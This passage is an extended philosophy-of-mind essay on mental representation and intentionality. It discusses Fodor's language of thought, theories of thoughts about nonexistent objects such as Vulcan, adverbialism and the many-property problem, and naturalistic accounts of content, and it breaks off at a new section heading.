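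Suppose Le Verrier believes that Uranus is straying from its path, and that if it is, an unseen planet is pulling on it. These beliefs cause him to conclude that an unseen planet is pulling on Uranus. They also support that conclusion, since if they are true, it must be true too. It is not obvious why the conclusion his beliefs cause should be one they support, because a belief's meaning doesn't seem like something that could have physical effects in a brain.

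On Fodor's theory, the agreement comes from the form of the sentences. One of Le Verrier's inner sentences has the form "if P, then Q" and another is P. A mechanism could detect that P matches the first half of the longer sentence, and then add Q to the belief box. It could do this without using the meanings of P and Q. But whenever the first two sentences are true, the one it adds is true too. Computers already make inferences this way, so we know a physical thing can do it.

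Fodor explains action similarly. If John wants it to rain, and believes that it won't rain unless he washes his car, then other things being equal he will try to wash his car. The belief is silly, but washing the car makes sense given that belief. On Fodor's theory, the sentences behind the belief and the desire share a part that means that it rains, and a mechanism can use this match.

Inner sentences could also explain how we can think so many different thoughts. Anyone who can think of the planet beyond Uranus can think of the planet beyond that one, and so on, within the limits of memory and patience. Nobody could have learned these thoughts one at a time. But a limited stock of words and rules for combining them can produce an unlimited number of sentences, so we should expect this ability if we think in a language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*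 lists this among the main arguments for Fodor's view, along with the related fact that our abilities to think different thoughts come in clusters. For example, someone who can think that Uranus pulls on Neptune can usually think that Neptune pulls on Uranus.

These are good reasons to believe that mental representations have parts that we can recombine, but weaker reasons to believe that the representations are sentences. A map also has parts, and a mapmaker who can show one town to the north of another can also show it to the south. It is less clear how a map could represent that if Uranus is straying, something is pulling on it. This may be why Fodor's argument about inference is the better argument for mental sentences.

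Finally, inner sentences could explain how a person can believe something of Hesperus and deny it of Phosphorus when both are Venus. She has two inner names for the planet, which differ in form. A mechanism that checked her belief box for contradictions would look for a sentence together with its negation. It would not find such a pair in "Hesperus is shining" and "Phosphorus is not shining", because they contain different names. The difference between the names also explains why the two beliefs can lead her to do different things. If she learns that Hesperus is Phosphorus, she gains a sentence that connects the names, and the mechanism can use it to find the contradiction.

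Rescorla (2023), in *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, points out that Fodor departs from Frege here. Frege held that a name's sense determines what the name refers to. Fodor gives the role of senses to inner words, which he distinguishes by their form, and a word's form doesn't determine what it refers to.

Fodor's own examples show that people with the same inner sentence can be thinking about different things. Suppose that Sam and Misha each think "I'm ill". They have the same sentence in their heads, which explains why they behave alike. But Sam's thought is about Sam and Misha's is about Misha, so one could be true while the other is false. Likewise, if there were two lakes called Lake Erie, two people near different ones might both think "Lake Erie is wet" but be thinking about different lakes. If they were thinking about their inner sentences, it would be hard to see how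 their thoughts differed.

### Who reads the sentences?

Nothing so far explains why an inner sentence means anything, as Fodor acknowledges. He describes a machine that answers baseball questions, replying to one of them with "Robin Roberts, who won 28", and denies that it has thereby referred to Roberts. The programmer may interpret the printout as about Roberts, but the interpretation has no effect on what the machine does. When Fodor himself thinks about Roberts, the computations in his head don't explain the reference either. He suggests that what makes the difference is "something about the way that he and I are embedded in the world", and leaves the explanation to another kind of psychology, which he doubts we will ever have.

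The schema therefore explains the intentionality of beliefs only by relying on the intentionality of inner sentences. That would be progress if we could explain the intentionality of the sentences in some other way, for instance by their causes or biological function, but not if they got their meaning as French sentences do, from the beliefs of the people who use them. Horst (1996) argues in *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality* that the notion of a symbol can't explain why mental states have meaning, though he doesn't think research in cognitive science needs it to.

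Critics have often put the problem more colourfully, saying that inner sentences need an inner reader. Le Verrier's letter could guide Galle to Neptune only because Galle could read. If Le Verrier had a sentence in his head, it seems that someone in there had to read it too. This reader would have to understand the sentence, and if understanding requires inner sentences, the reader would need some of its own, and a still smaller reader to understand them.

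The objection refutes the view that we think about things by inspecting representations of them. It fails against Fodor because it confuses using a sentence with understanding one. The mechanism that adds Q to the belief box uses the sentences it finds there, but it doesn't understand them, any more than a lock understands a key. If many such mechanisms can together do everything a reader would have done, there is no reader left to explain. The formality condition, which seemed to confine us to our representations, is what lets Fodor avoid the regress.

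Laurence and Margolis defend the language of thought against a related argument. Critics say philosophers invoke the language of thought to explain how we learn and understand languages like English, and why their sentences have meaning. They argue that the language of thought is also a language, so the same questions arise about it. Laurence and Margolis reply that the critics assume these explanations were the only reason to believe in a language of thought. As we have seen, there are others. Even if the language of thought did nothing to explain meaning, it could still explain how a thought about Uranus leads to a thought about an unseen planet.

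I think these replies succeed, but they show only that something can use an inner sentence without reading it. A key can turn a lock without being about anything. So the question of where the sentence's meaning comes from remains open, even though the lack of an inner reader isn't the problem.

### Doing without inner representations

Some philosophers, including Jay Garfield, think the right response is to give up inner representations. In *Intention (Doing Away with Mental Representation)*, Garfield argues that "mental representation" is a metaphor that we have forgotten is a metaphor. Literally, a representation stands in for something that isn't available, as photographs do for grandchildren who live far away. If the children are in the room, there is no need for a stand-in, and it is unclear who would benefit from one. Thoughts about absent children don't work like photographs either,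 since a grandmother can't find out what her grandson looks like by thinking about him.

This is a good argument against inner pictures that we look at, but a representation might be useful even if nobody looks at it. It could guide what the grandmother does, for example by getting her to set a place for the boy at dinner before he arrives. Garfield complains that other philosophers mistake questions about the objects of thought for questions about its vehicles. The argument from photographs seems to me to rest on a similar mistake, the assumption that a vehicle would be useful in the way an object is. Even the literal idea of a stand-in looks quite apt for planets that nobody has yet seen, since they really are unavailable.

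Garfield also objects to the language of thought on more empirical grounds. Nobody has found anything in the brain that looks much like its symbols, and models in which information is spread across many simple units have done well without them. Garfield recognises that this evidence counts against mental sentences more than against representations, since most people who build such models say that the patterns in them represent things, though Garfield thinks they shouldn't.

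Dispositionalists are less hostile to representations but think believing doesn't require them. On their view, to believe that it is raining is to be disposed to take an umbrella, be surprised by dry pavements, infer that the picnic is off, and so on, whatever goes on inside the believer. In *Three Views of Language & the Mind*, Speaks (2003) defends a related view, on which our beliefs depend on what we perceive, how we are disposed to act, and the public language we speak.

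Dispositionalism about belief fits the way we decide what people believe, since we have never looked inside one another's heads for sentences. But dispositions usually have some basis. A rubber band stretches because of what it is made of, and if Le Verrier was disposed to reason and act as though Neptune lay beyond Uranus, something in his brain presumably explains why. It could be an inner sentence, so a dispositionalist can still accept that there are inner sentences.

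Pautz tries to show that the two views conflict by imagining one of our ancestors, who has no public language. Experimenters show her pairs of coloured chips. Pressing a button brings her cheese if the colours look different and a shock if they look the same. She sees a red chip and a green chip, believes that they look different, and presses. On the last trial, because of a malfunction, the sentence that goes into her belief box means that the colours look the same. Part of another sentence also has this meaning, so that sentence now means that pressing when the colours look the same will bring cheese. The two errors cancel out, and she presses as before.

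Pautz stipulates that the subject's experience and dispositions are all exactly the same as on the earlier trials. Yet Fodor's theory seems to imply that she now believes that red and green look the same. Her inner sentences still cause her behaviour in the way beliefs do. They also keep their usual meanings, because Fodor can allow for mistakes only if inner words keep their meanings through occasional misuse. Pautz thinks the subject's beliefs obviously haven't changed, only their vehicles. Fodor could impose stricter conditions for being in the belief box, but Pautz argues that people would then not count as having beliefs they plainly have.

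I share the intuition, but I am less sure that the case is possible as described. She could draw any number of further conclusions from how the colours look, and her dispositions will stay the same only if the errors cancel out in all of them. That may take a great many altered sentences, and by then we might say that the inner word for "same" has come to mean "different". Fodor would disagree, since he doesn't think that a word's meaning depends on the inferences we make with it.

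If Pautz is right, believing does not consist in having a certain sentence in one's head. Inner sentences could still exist, though, and could still help cause her to press the button.

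## What are thoughts about nonexistent things about?

An inner sentence may have guided Le Verrier's search for Vulcan, but he was looking for a planet, not a sentence, and the planet did not exist. Several philosophical accounts of what he was thinking about do not treat representations as the objects of thought. A good account should explain how his thoughts about Vulcan differed from Babinet's about Hyperion, and how we can truly say that Vulcan does not exist. It should also make the truth of Le Verrier's beliefs about Neptune, which does exist, depend on the planet itself.

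It doesn't help much to say that Le Verrier only seemed to himself to be thinking about Vulcan. Kriegel (2007), in *Intentional Inexistence and Phenomenal Intentionality*, points out that the puzzle then returns in a new form. If thinking about Vulcan looks like a relation to Vulcan, so does seeming to think about it.

### Russell's descriptions

Russell's theory of descriptions, which Quine used against McX, is at its best with denials of existence. Let V stand for "is a planet inside Mercury's orbit that causes Mercury's excess motion". On Russell's analysis, "Vulcan exists" means that exactly one thing is V:

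∃x (Vx ∧ ∀y (Vy → y = x))

In words, something is V, and anything that is V is that same thing. "Vulcan does not exist" negates this:

¬∃x (Vx ∧ ∀y (Vy → y = x))

The negation is true, and no symbol in it names Vulcan. To say that Vulcan crosses the face of the Sun, we add that the one thing that is V also crosses the Sun. The result is false because nothing is V. Babinet's beliefs about Hyperion involved a different description, so they were different from beliefs about Vulcan.

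Searching is a little harder to analyze. "Le Verrier looked for Vulcan" can't mean that exactly one thing is V and Le Verrier looked for it, since that is false. But we can say that he was trying to make it true that he had found a planet that was V. In Bourget and Mendelovici's dialogue, Abstractus treats desires similarly, so that someone who desires a beer desires *that he have* a beer. Other attitudes, such as worship, are hard to analyze this way. The Greeks worshipped Zeus, but it is hard to think of a "that" clause that could complete "The Greeks worshipped that...".

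In September 1846, the description "the planet that disturbs Uranus" picked out Neptune, so Neptune could make Le Verrier's beliefs true or false. But a description that contains mistakes, like an idea that has to fit a planet, may fit nothing or fit the wrong planet. If a child can distinguish Neptune only as the planet with the largest moon, the description fits Jupiter, but the child's mistaken belief is still about Neptune. Most philosophers now reject the theory that names work like descriptions, largely because of Saul Kripke's objections, though it still has defenders.

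Russell's analysis is therefore more convincing for Vulcan, which Le Verrier introduced by a description, than for Neptune once people could see it and talk about it. This difference does not support the split view, because it depends on how someone thinks of a planet, not on whether the planet exists. Before Galle observed Neptune, people thought of it by description too, as they did Vulcan.

### Objects that do not exist

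Alexius Meinong, another of Brentano's students, was willing to count Vulcan as an object, but one that does not exist. Terence Parsons developed a modern version of the theory in 1980. Crane explains that on such theories, the things that exist are only some of the things there are. On this view, Le Verrier thought about Vulcan just as he thought about Neptune, and "Vulcan does not exist" is true because Vulcan is one of the things that do not exist.

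But if every description has an object, so does "the existing planet inside Mercury's orbit", and that object would seemingly have to exist. Meinong's pupil Ernst Mally suggested two solutions, and *Meinong Strikes Again* (Mari and Paolini Paoletti, 2013) traces a modern version of the theory to each. One is to distinguish properties that characterise an object, such as being a planet, from properties that do not, such as existing. A description then guarantees only that its object has the characterising properties it mentions. But orbiting inside Mercury's orbit seems to characterise Vulcan, so Le Verrier's belief that Vulcan orbited there would have been true.

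Mally's other suggestion avoids this result by distinguishing two ways of having a property. Neptune is a planet in the ordinary way, whereas Vulcan is only specified as being one. Le Verrier believed that Vulcan was a planet in the ordinary way, so he was wrong.

Crane finds the Meinongian approach obscure. A Meinongian has to explain what distinguishes things that exist from things that don't, and what makes two people's thoughts concern the same nonexistent thing. Nonexistent things would also be strangely incomplete. Crane borrows an example from Anscombe, who observed that she could think of a man without thinking of a man of any particular height, but could not hit a man without hitting one of some particular height. Crane asks what colour hair a man of no particular height would have, and how his hair could have no colour. A Meinongian may reply that only existing things have to be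 complete, but Crane can't see what being incomplete would amount to.

Moltmann (2024), in *Nonexistent Objects*, argues that we generate such objects when we try to refer to something and fail. This might help with Crane's question about sameness, since astronomers who took the name "Vulcan" from Le Verrier could have been thinking about the object his failed attempt generated. But it would be odd if Le Verrier spent years looking for something that his own mistake had produced.

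Another suggestion is that Vulcan exists, but not in our world. The philosopher David Lewis held that other possible worlds are as real as ours, so one could say that Le Verrier was thinking about a planet in one of them. Kriegel objects that nothing in another world can affect us, and that we can represent only what we have some causal contact with. But this would also rule out representing Bigfoot, which has had no causal contact with anyone, and Kriegel insists that we can represent Bigfoot. A better objection is that many possible worlds contain a planet that fits Le Verrier's description, and nothing in his thinking determined which one it was about.

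Radical relationists hold that thinking is always a relation to what we think about, and that some relations can hold even if one of the things related doesn't exist. Kriegel thinks this would make intentionality a suspicious exception among relations, since nobody has kicked a dragon or sat on a magic rug. A radical relationist can answer that it is rash to generalise from kicking, and that there are other exceptions, such as lions being smaller than dragons. Kriegel takes "lions are smaller than dragons" to be short for a conditional: if there were dragons, lions would be smaller than them. He adds that we can't treat thinking the same way, because Le Verrier actually thought about the nonexistent planet Vulcan. But "smaller than" seems to mean the same thing whether we compare lions with elephants or with dragons, so radical relationists can fairly complain that Kriegel has invented an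 ambiguity to protect his principle.

The complaint has some force, and the view is attractive because it treats Vulcan and Neptune alike. But a radical relationist may also want to avoid saying that there *are* nonexistent objects. If there is no Vulcan and no Hyperion in any sense, it is unclear how a relation to one could differ from a relation to the other. One could say that the relations differ, just as thinking of Venus as Hesperus and thinking of it as Phosphorus might be two relations to one planet. But then the relations would explain how the thoughts differ, which is what the objects were supposed to explain.

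### Objects with no nature of their own

Crane wants to say that every thought has an object without adding to the things there are. He begins by drawing out a consequence of Searle's claim that the object of a thought is just an ordinary thing:

1. Every intentional object is an ordinary thing that exists.
2. A thought's intentional object is whatever the thought is about.
3. Some thoughts are about what does not exist.

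Therefore, some things that exist do not exist.

Crane rejects Searle's claim that every intentional object is an ordinary existing thing. For Crane, a thought's intentional object is by definition what the thought is about, so Searle's claim would imply that nobody thinks about things that do not exist. Crane thinks we can hardly deny that people do.

Crane denies that intentional objects are entities of any particular kind, including nonexistent ones. He thinks that "intentional object" works like "object of attention", not like "physical object". A physical object is a physical thing, but "thing of attention" makes no sense. Physical objects have something in common, such as a location in space and time, while intentional objects need have nothing in common except that someone's mind is directed on them. Crane concludes that intentional objects, considered as such, "have no nature". For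 example, a musician may notice an interrupted cadence that a less trained listener misses. The cadence is then an intentional object for the musician and not for the other listener, but we learn nothing from this about what cadences are.

On this view, Neptune and Vulcan were both objects of Le Verrier's thought, though only Neptune existed. This is what we would ordinarily say, and it resembles Anscombe's account of the older use of "object". Crane disagrees with her about grammar. He thinks that if grammar and the nature of thought are connected, we should use thought to explain grammar.

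In *Talking About Intentional Objects*, Gorman (2006) says that Crane has explained what intentional objects are *not*. If someone notices a boat, we can understand how the boat becomes an object of attention, and why this has nothing to do with the nature of boats. But when there is no boat, there is nothing that could become the object of attention.

Gorman proposes that when we talk about a thought's object, we are really talking about what the thought requires to be true. Suppose that Sophie, who has no dog, tells Teresa that she has one. Teresa thinks that Sophie's dog is small, and her thought is true only if Sophie has a dog. For Gorman, that is what we mean by calling Sophie's dog the object of her thought. If Teresa comes to think that the dog doesn't exist, that thought is true only if there is no such dog. Liking the dog is neither true nor false, but Gorman says that it presupposes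 a belief that is true or false.

Le Verrier's thought was about Vulcan because it required there to be a planet inside Mercury's orbit. This seems to explain much of what we say about Vulcan well, but it works less well for attitudes that don't depend on believing their object exists. For example, people admire Sherlock Holmes while knowing that he never existed.

Gorman also applies his proposal to real things, so that "Neptune was the object of Le Verrier's thought" describes the thought and not Neptune. This seems to go too far. If Le Verrier thought about Neptune, then Neptune is a planet that he thought about, just as it is a planet that Galle saw. The requirement that there be a planet characterizes the kind of thought Le Verrier had. It is a further fact that a planet met this requirement, and in the case of Vulcan none did.

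### Abstract contents

Many philosophers identify what a thought requires with an abstract proposition. In Bourget and Mendelovici's dialogue, Abstractus holds that thinking is a relation to such a content, which exists outside space and time whether or not anyone thinks it. The proposition that a planet orbits inside Mercury's orbit exists even though the planet does not, and it differs from any proposition about Hyperion. The veridical-belief objection does not apply to this view if propositions are treated as the contents of thoughts and not as their objects, because Neptune can still make beliefs about Neptune true.

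Concretus protests that he wants a concrete beer, not something abstract. Abstractus answers that the content of his desire is that he has a concrete beer, and that the desire is satisfied when he has one. Concretus also thinks he can have in mind a particular earbud, which he calls Earb. Abstractus points out that Concretus could not tell if someone replaced Earb with an identical earbud, and infers that Earb itself is not part of the content of his thought. This inference is doubtful if, as in the case of Martin's rubber ducks, two thoughts can seem the same to a person and still be about different things.

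Bourget (2019), in *Relational vs Adverbial Conceptions of Phenomenal Intentionality*, defends a relational view of conscious states and describes its main difficulty as a dilemma about properties. On an Aristotelian view, properties exist only if something has them, so there may be too few to account for everything we represent. An Aristotelian can account for thoughts about Vulcan, because real things have properties such as being a planet and orbiting the Sun, and we can combine them. Colour may be harder. In the dialogue, a third speaker, Mentalicus, suggests that nothing outside us has redness as we see it, because surfaces only reflect light in various proportions. If so, an Aristotelian can't explain what we represent when a tomato looks red. A Platonist can, but only by accepting properties that nothing has. Abstractus is happy to accept them if they help to explain intentionality.

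What people represent affects what they feel, infer and do. Mentalicus doubts that a relation to something outside space and time could affect a person in this way. Abstractus replies that for a Platonist, a tomato is round because of its relation to the abstract property of roundness, so Platonists already accept that relations to abstract things can make a concrete difference. This reply may show that the view is coherent, but it does little to explain how a person comes to be related to a proposition.

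The worry is less pressing if propositions only classify thoughts. We use the number 17 to give Neptune's mass in Earth masses, but we don't have to explain how the number makes Neptune heavy. But then something about Le Verrier's state of mind must make a particular proposition the right one to use.

### Thinking Bigfoot-wise

According to adverbialists, thoughts differ from one another only in how the person is thinking. C. J. Ducasse and Roderick Chisholm developed an adverbial theory of perception as an alternative to sense data. In "Jim walks slowly", the word "slowly" describes how Jim walks and doesn't relate him to a thing called slowness. Likewise, on their theory, someone who perceives red perceives "redly". Kriegel extends this to thought in general. To think of Bigfoot is to think "Bigfoot-wise", which involves no relation to Bigfoot. Le Verrier thought Vulcan-wise, and Babinet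 thought Hyperion-wise.

These paraphrases show that we can describe thinking without mentioning a relation, so the idea of thought without a relation at least makes sense. Kriegel doesn't claim that they prove anything about the nature of thought. He accepts the idea because, on this view, we can think about what doesn't exist without being related to it.

Kriegel allows that people can be related to what they think about. On his view, a man who thinks of his mother may well be related to her in thought, but this is because he thinks mother-wise, not the other way round. Le Verrier likewise thought Neptune-wise, and since Neptune existed, he could also be related to it, and it could make his belief true. Kriegel still has to explain why thinking Neptune-wise should relate anyone to that planet in particular.

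Adverbialism also explains incomplete thoughts. In Kriegel's example, someone can think of a parrot without thinking of a blue-eyed parrot or a brown-eyed parrot. On this view, the person thinks parrot-wise, but neither blue-eyed-parrot-wise nor brown-eyed-parrot-wise, so the thought doesn't require a parrot whose eyes have no definite colour.

### The many-property problem

The best-known objection to adverbialism comes from Frank Jackson, who raised it against the theory of perception in 1977. He used colours and shapes, but an astronomical example works just as well. Compare these thoughts:

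- (A) a thought about a bright planet and a faint comet
- (B) a thought about a faint planet and a bright comet

They are clearly different. But if each adverb describes the thinking separately, then someone who has either thought is thinking bright-wise, planet-wise, faint-wise and comet-wise. If T is the act of thinking, both thoughts come out as

Bright(T) ∧ Planet(T) ∧ Faint(T) ∧ Comet(T)

The order of the parts makes no difference, so adverbialism seems to imply that A and B are the same kind of thought. Someone who posits objects of thought can say that in A the planet is bright and the comet is faint, but the adverbialist has only one act of thinking to which all four adverbs apply.

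An obvious response is to fuse the adverbs. In A the person thinks bright-planet-wise and faint-comet-wise, and in B faint-planet-wise and bright-comet-wise. This separates the thoughts, but we can no longer explain why someone who is thinking of a bright planet is thinking of a planet. If "bright-planet-wise" is a single unstructured term, it contains "planet-wise" only as "pineapple" contains "apple", so we can't infer from the terms alone that someone thinking bright-planet-wise is also thinking planet-wise.

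Kriegel replies that an inference can be good without depending on the parts of a word. If this is a strawberry, it is a berry in the everyday sense, but not because it is both a straw and a berry. Being a strawberry is a specific way of being a berry, just as being scarlet is a specific way of being red. Philosophers call the specific property a determinate and the general one a determinable. Anything that has a determinate also has the determinable it falls under. So if thinking bright-planet-wise is a determinate of thinking planet-wise, anyone who thinks bright-planet-wise also thinks planet-wise.

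Grzankowski (2018), in *The Determinable-Determinate Relation Can't Save Adverbialism*, observes that this relation also requires anything with a determinable property to have one of its determinates. A blue stone, for example, must be turquoise, cerulean or some other shade of blue. It follows that nobody can think just planet-wise. A person who thinks of a planet must also think of a bright planet, a ringed planet, or some other more specific kind.

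Grzankowski gives the example of Mary, who knows that someone has left simple puzzle pieces all over her desk and comes to believe that there is a square on it. She is thinking about a square, but not necessarily about a red square, a bumpy square, or any other particular sort. Kriegel's account requires her to have at least "one thought too many".

This objection seems right, and it is especially awkward for Kriegel because it threatens his account of incomplete thoughts. He could explain how someone thinks of a parrot without having a particular eye colour in mind. But if thinking parrot-wise is a determinable, the person must be thinking of a more specific sort of parrot, even if the extra detail doesn't concern its eyes.

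An adverbialist might use a different relation, such as the one between being a bachelor and being unmarried. Grzankowski leaves this possibility open but notes that the adverbialist would have to accept the connections between thoughts as brute facts. A theory on which thoughts have objects seems to explain them. A bright planet is a planet, so anyone who thinks of a bright planet thinks of a planet.

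However, Crane and Grzankowski (2022), in *The Significance of the Many Property Problem*, argue that all the leading theories of perceptual experience face a version of Jackson's problem. Suppose that experiencing something red and round is a relation to the proposition that something is red and round. This proposition entails that something is red, which appears to explain why the experience is also an experience of red. But the proposition that something is red also entails that something is red and 2 + 2 = 4, and nobody has a visual experience of that. The theorist has to accept some entailments and exclude others without an independent reason. Theories on which we are related to ordinary objects face a similar problem, because a red tomato has microscopic properties that we do not experience. So Jackson's problem is not by itself a good reason to reject adverbialism about perception.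 The same seems true of adverbialism about belief, since people do not believe everything that follows from what they believe.

Some adverbialists hope to solve the problem by looking more closely at how adverbs work. D’Ambrosio, in *A New Perceptual Adverbialism*, treats the grammatical object of a perceptual verb as supplying an adverbial modifier. *How to be an adverbialist about phenomenal intentionality* (2018) recommends an ontology of events and argues that the resulting semantics overcomes recent objections.

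A simple repair is to say that thoughts have parts. In A, one part of the thinking could be both bright-wise and planet-wise, and another part both faint-wise and comet-wise. This distinguishes A from B, and we can still ignore "bright-wise" and infer that the person is thinking planet-wise. But parts alone are not enough, because the thought that Uranus pulls on Neptune seems to have the same parts as the thought that Neptune pulls on Uranus. The adverbialist also has to say how the parts are arranged, and the result begins to look a lot like a sentence in the language of thought, which adverbialism doesn't rule out.

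### Contents as aspects of the mind

Mentalicus defends the aspect view, and Mendelovici holds a version of it. On this view, contents are aspects of mental states, such as their properties, and do not exist independently of the mind. When someone experiences a red triangle, for example, the content is the reddish, triangular character of the experience. Kriegel's adverbialism can be seen as one version of the view. Thoughts about Vulcan present no difficulty for this view, because our minds supply their contents whether or not Vulcan exists.

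Mentalicus's view is probably the closest current one to the representation-as-object view. Mentalicus even says that in perception we are "only experiencing aspects of our own minds". Concretus objects that when he wants a beer, he would then be wanting a mental beer, which seems worse than wanting an abstract one.

If we think *about* these aspects, the veridical-belief objection applies. Le Verrier's belief that Neptune lies beyond Uranus would be about an aspect of his mind, and no aspect of his mind lies beyond Uranus. *Intentionality as intentional inexistence*, a defence of Brentano, comes close to this position. It identifies the object a mental act is directed at with the immanent object the act contains. The objection seems to apply to this view too, unless the proposed non-relational reading of Brentano means that the immanent object is not really an object.

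Mentalicus can avoid the objection by distinguishing two roles that contents might play. In their cognitive role, they are what we entertain and use in inference and action. In their "alethic" role, they set conditions that the world must meet for a thought to be true. A content could play the cognitive role without playing the alethic one. If so, having a certain aspect in mind is not the same as attributing a property to it, and Le Verrier's belief is not false just because his mind lacks the properties of a planet.

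We then need another account of what makes the belief true. According to Mentalicus, most thoughts get their truth conditions from criteria that the thinker accepts, usually without putting them into words. For perception, people might accept that an experience is accurate if the world matches it in every quality except being mental. By this criterion, when someone looking through a telescope has an experience with a bluish, round character, the experience is accurate if something out there is blue and round in just that way without being an experience. Mentalicus allows that people may accept different criteria, and treats which ones they accept as an empirical question.

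The account might give the right results for Neptune. If Le Verrier accepts that his Neptune-thoughts are true only if a certain planet is a certain way, then how that planet is can determine whether they are true. A colleague's contents are numerically distinct from Le Verrier's but can be of the same type, and the two astronomers can disagree if their criteria pick out the same planet.

It seems that Le Verrier cannot accept a criterion about a planet unless he can already think about planets. Abstractus raises a worry of this kind, and Mentalicus answers that we may be able to refer directly to our own contents and their features, then work outwards, perhaps by thinking of whatever resembles *this* but is not mental. This gives the regress a stopping point, which defenders of ideas as immediate objects could not do. Still, the thought uses the notions of resemblance and of not being mental,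 and we would have to explain how contents inside the mind let anyone think about things outside it. Matching is also hard to apply to thoughts about distance. Perhaps a planet's colour could resemble the bluish character of an experience, but it is difficult to say what in Le Verrier's mind could resemble 30 astronomical units.

David Papineau makes this point about experience. Mendelovici (2023), in *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience*, agrees with him that experiences are non-relational states and that consciousness alone does not give them truth conditions. But unlike him, she thinks they are essentially representational. Papineau replies that her account contains "nothing that involves mental items laying claim to something beyond themselves". Since they agree on so much, the dispute may be partly about the word "representational". But Papineau seems to be right on the ordinary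 meaning of "about", because if a Neptune-content leaves open what would make a thought true, having that content is not yet thinking about Neptune.

### Does consciousness supply aboutness?

Kriegel and Mendelovici both trace content to consciousness. Kriegel has a particular reason to do so, because it is unclear what it could mean for something to represent Bigfoot-wise. Nothing about the shape of the written word "Bigfoot" makes it represent Bigfoot, and in another language it could mean New York City. Conscious experiences seem different. Kriegel thinks that when someone visualises Bigfoot, the phenomenal character of the experience (what it is like to have it) is enough to direct it at Bigfoot.

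Kriegel argues that experience is inherently directed at the world. One reason he gives is that a visual experience, such as that of a box of raspberries, can be more or less accurate, depending on whether things are as they seem. He also imagines a machine that swaps a person's experiences of red and green. While she watches pictures of red apples on a screen, an operator sometimes replaces the picture with one of a green apple and sometimes uses the machine instead. She can't tell which has happened, because either way the apple seems to have changed.

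To show that this directedness isn't a relation, Kriegel imagines a soul alone in empty space that happens to have experiences just like ours. The soul has nothing to be related to, but he thinks that when it visualises a camel, its experience is clearly about a camel. Someone who doubts that phenomenal character is enough for aboutness is unlikely to agree. Kriegel concedes that there may be no neutral way to choose between his view and the view that all intentionality, including that of experience, is relational.

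Most of our beliefs are not conscious at any given moment. Le Verrier presumably still believed in Vulcan while he was asleep. Kriegel says non-conscious states, like words, get their intentionality from conscious ones. One of his arguments is that a state represents something only if it could represent it *to* someone, and that only conscious states can do this by themselves. Another starts from Dennett's idea that a state has content if it is useful to interpret it as having content. An interpretation has content too, so if all content needed an interpretation, there would be an infinite regress. Kriegel thinks conscious states are the best candidates for stopping it. If he is right, no machine without consciousness could have original intentionality. But the regress shows at most that some states have content without interpretation, and causal and functional theories offer candidates other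 than conscious states.

Sacchi (2021), in *Is so-called Phenomenal Intentionality Real Intentionality?*, accepts that consciousness is relevant to intentionality but denies that it supplies aboutness. A thought can be about something that doesn't exist, as Le Verrier's was about Vulcan. It also presents its object in a particular way, so Le Verrier could think of Neptune both as the body disturbing Uranus and as the body Galle had seen. Sacchi argues that phenomenal intentionality has neither feature. One way to see the difficulty is to suppose that consciousness presents us with appearances. An appearance exists whenever the experience does, and a different appearance is a different thing presented, not the same thing presented in another way.

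A defender can reply that an experience counts as intentional if it is accurate or inaccurate, as with the raspberries. But an experience with the same character could be equally accurate about another box. Kriegel discusses a similar case, in which you think of your mother and your duplicate on a duplicate Earth thinks of theirs. He prefers to say that you are both in the same representational state, which contains something like a hidden "my" or "here". This is a plausible account of what the two thinkers share. It also implies that if a duplicate Le Verrier had calculated the position of a duplicate Neptune, nothing in either man's consciousness would have determined which planet he was thinking about.

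## What makes an inner state about one thing rather than another?

A duplicate Le Verrier on a duplicate Earth would have been thinking about a planet other than Neptune, even though the two men's brains and experiences were exactly alike. So what made Le Verrier's inner states about Neptune must include something outside him. Most philosophers who have tried to say what it is want an answer that a biologist or physicist could accept. They appeal to causes, correlations or evolutionary history, and avoid notions like meaning and belief, which they are trying to explain. They also tend to start with systems much simpler than a person.

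### The frog's mistake

A frog darts out its tongue when something small and dark moves past. *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea, 2018) simplifies the case as follows. Light from a passing fly falls on the frog's retina. The pattern of light and shadow makes one of an array of nerve cells fire, and this firing, R, triggers a tongue dart to a particular place. The frog usually catches a fly. But an experimenter can also produce R by moving a dark pellet on a fine wire, and then the frog snaps at the pellet.

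Suppose a frog goes into the same inner state, R, when it sees a fly and when it sees a pellet. R might represent a fly, food, a small dark moving thing, or the pattern on the retina. We would like to say that the frog makes a mistake about the pellet, but many theories imply that R represents *a fly or a pellet*, in which case the frog is right both times. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

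The distality problem is to explain why R is about something in the world rather than the retinal pattern that always comes between the fly and R. Garson (2019), in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, illustrates the problem with a snake and a snake-shaped impression on the retina. We normally think that people see snakes rather than the retinal impressions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives a good reason for this. If you represented a chair across the room only as a stream of light or a pattern of firing in your retinas, you would not try to walk over and sit on it.

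This problem matters a great deal for the veridical-belief objection. If a theory implies that visual states represent retinal patterns, then Galle's observation of Neptune was about his own eye, and so presumably was any belief that got its content from such observations. Instead of saying that people think about their ideas, we would be saying that they think about their retinas or nerve signals. The objection would still apply, because neither an idea nor a retinal pattern is a planet beyond Uranus.

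### Resemblance and structure

The oldest theory is that an inner state represents whatever it resembles. But the picture of the man on the hill showed that resemblance is too ambiguous to settle what a state represents, and a firing nerve cell does not look like a fly.

A more promising theory is based on shared structure. On a map, the distances between symbols correspond to the distances between towns, although the symbols don't look like towns. Similarly, a set of inner states might represent a set of things because the relations among the states correspond to the relations among the things.

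But structures are too easy to match. Shea observes that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London correspond to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India, if we can choose which pebble goes with what. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with the frog's cells. Neighbouring cells correspond to neighbouring places, but that correspondence alone does not determine whether they are the places of flies, of pellets, or of spots on the retina.

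Its defenders therefore add that the system has to *use* the correspondence. Artiga (2026) calls this view "structuralism": some mechanisms are clear cases of representation because they use a structural correspondence to accomplish a task. For example, a rat has cells that fire when it is in particular places. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, and the rat seems to use this pattern to work out short routes.

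The frog's behavior doesn't depend on how its cells are related, because only one fires at a time and each triggers its own tongue dart. Shea says the same about honeybees. The direction and length of a bee's dance correspond to the direction and distance of nectar, but the bees that watch respond to one dance at a time, without comparing dances. If R has a content, that content must come from something other than a structure the frog uses.

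### Causes and correlations

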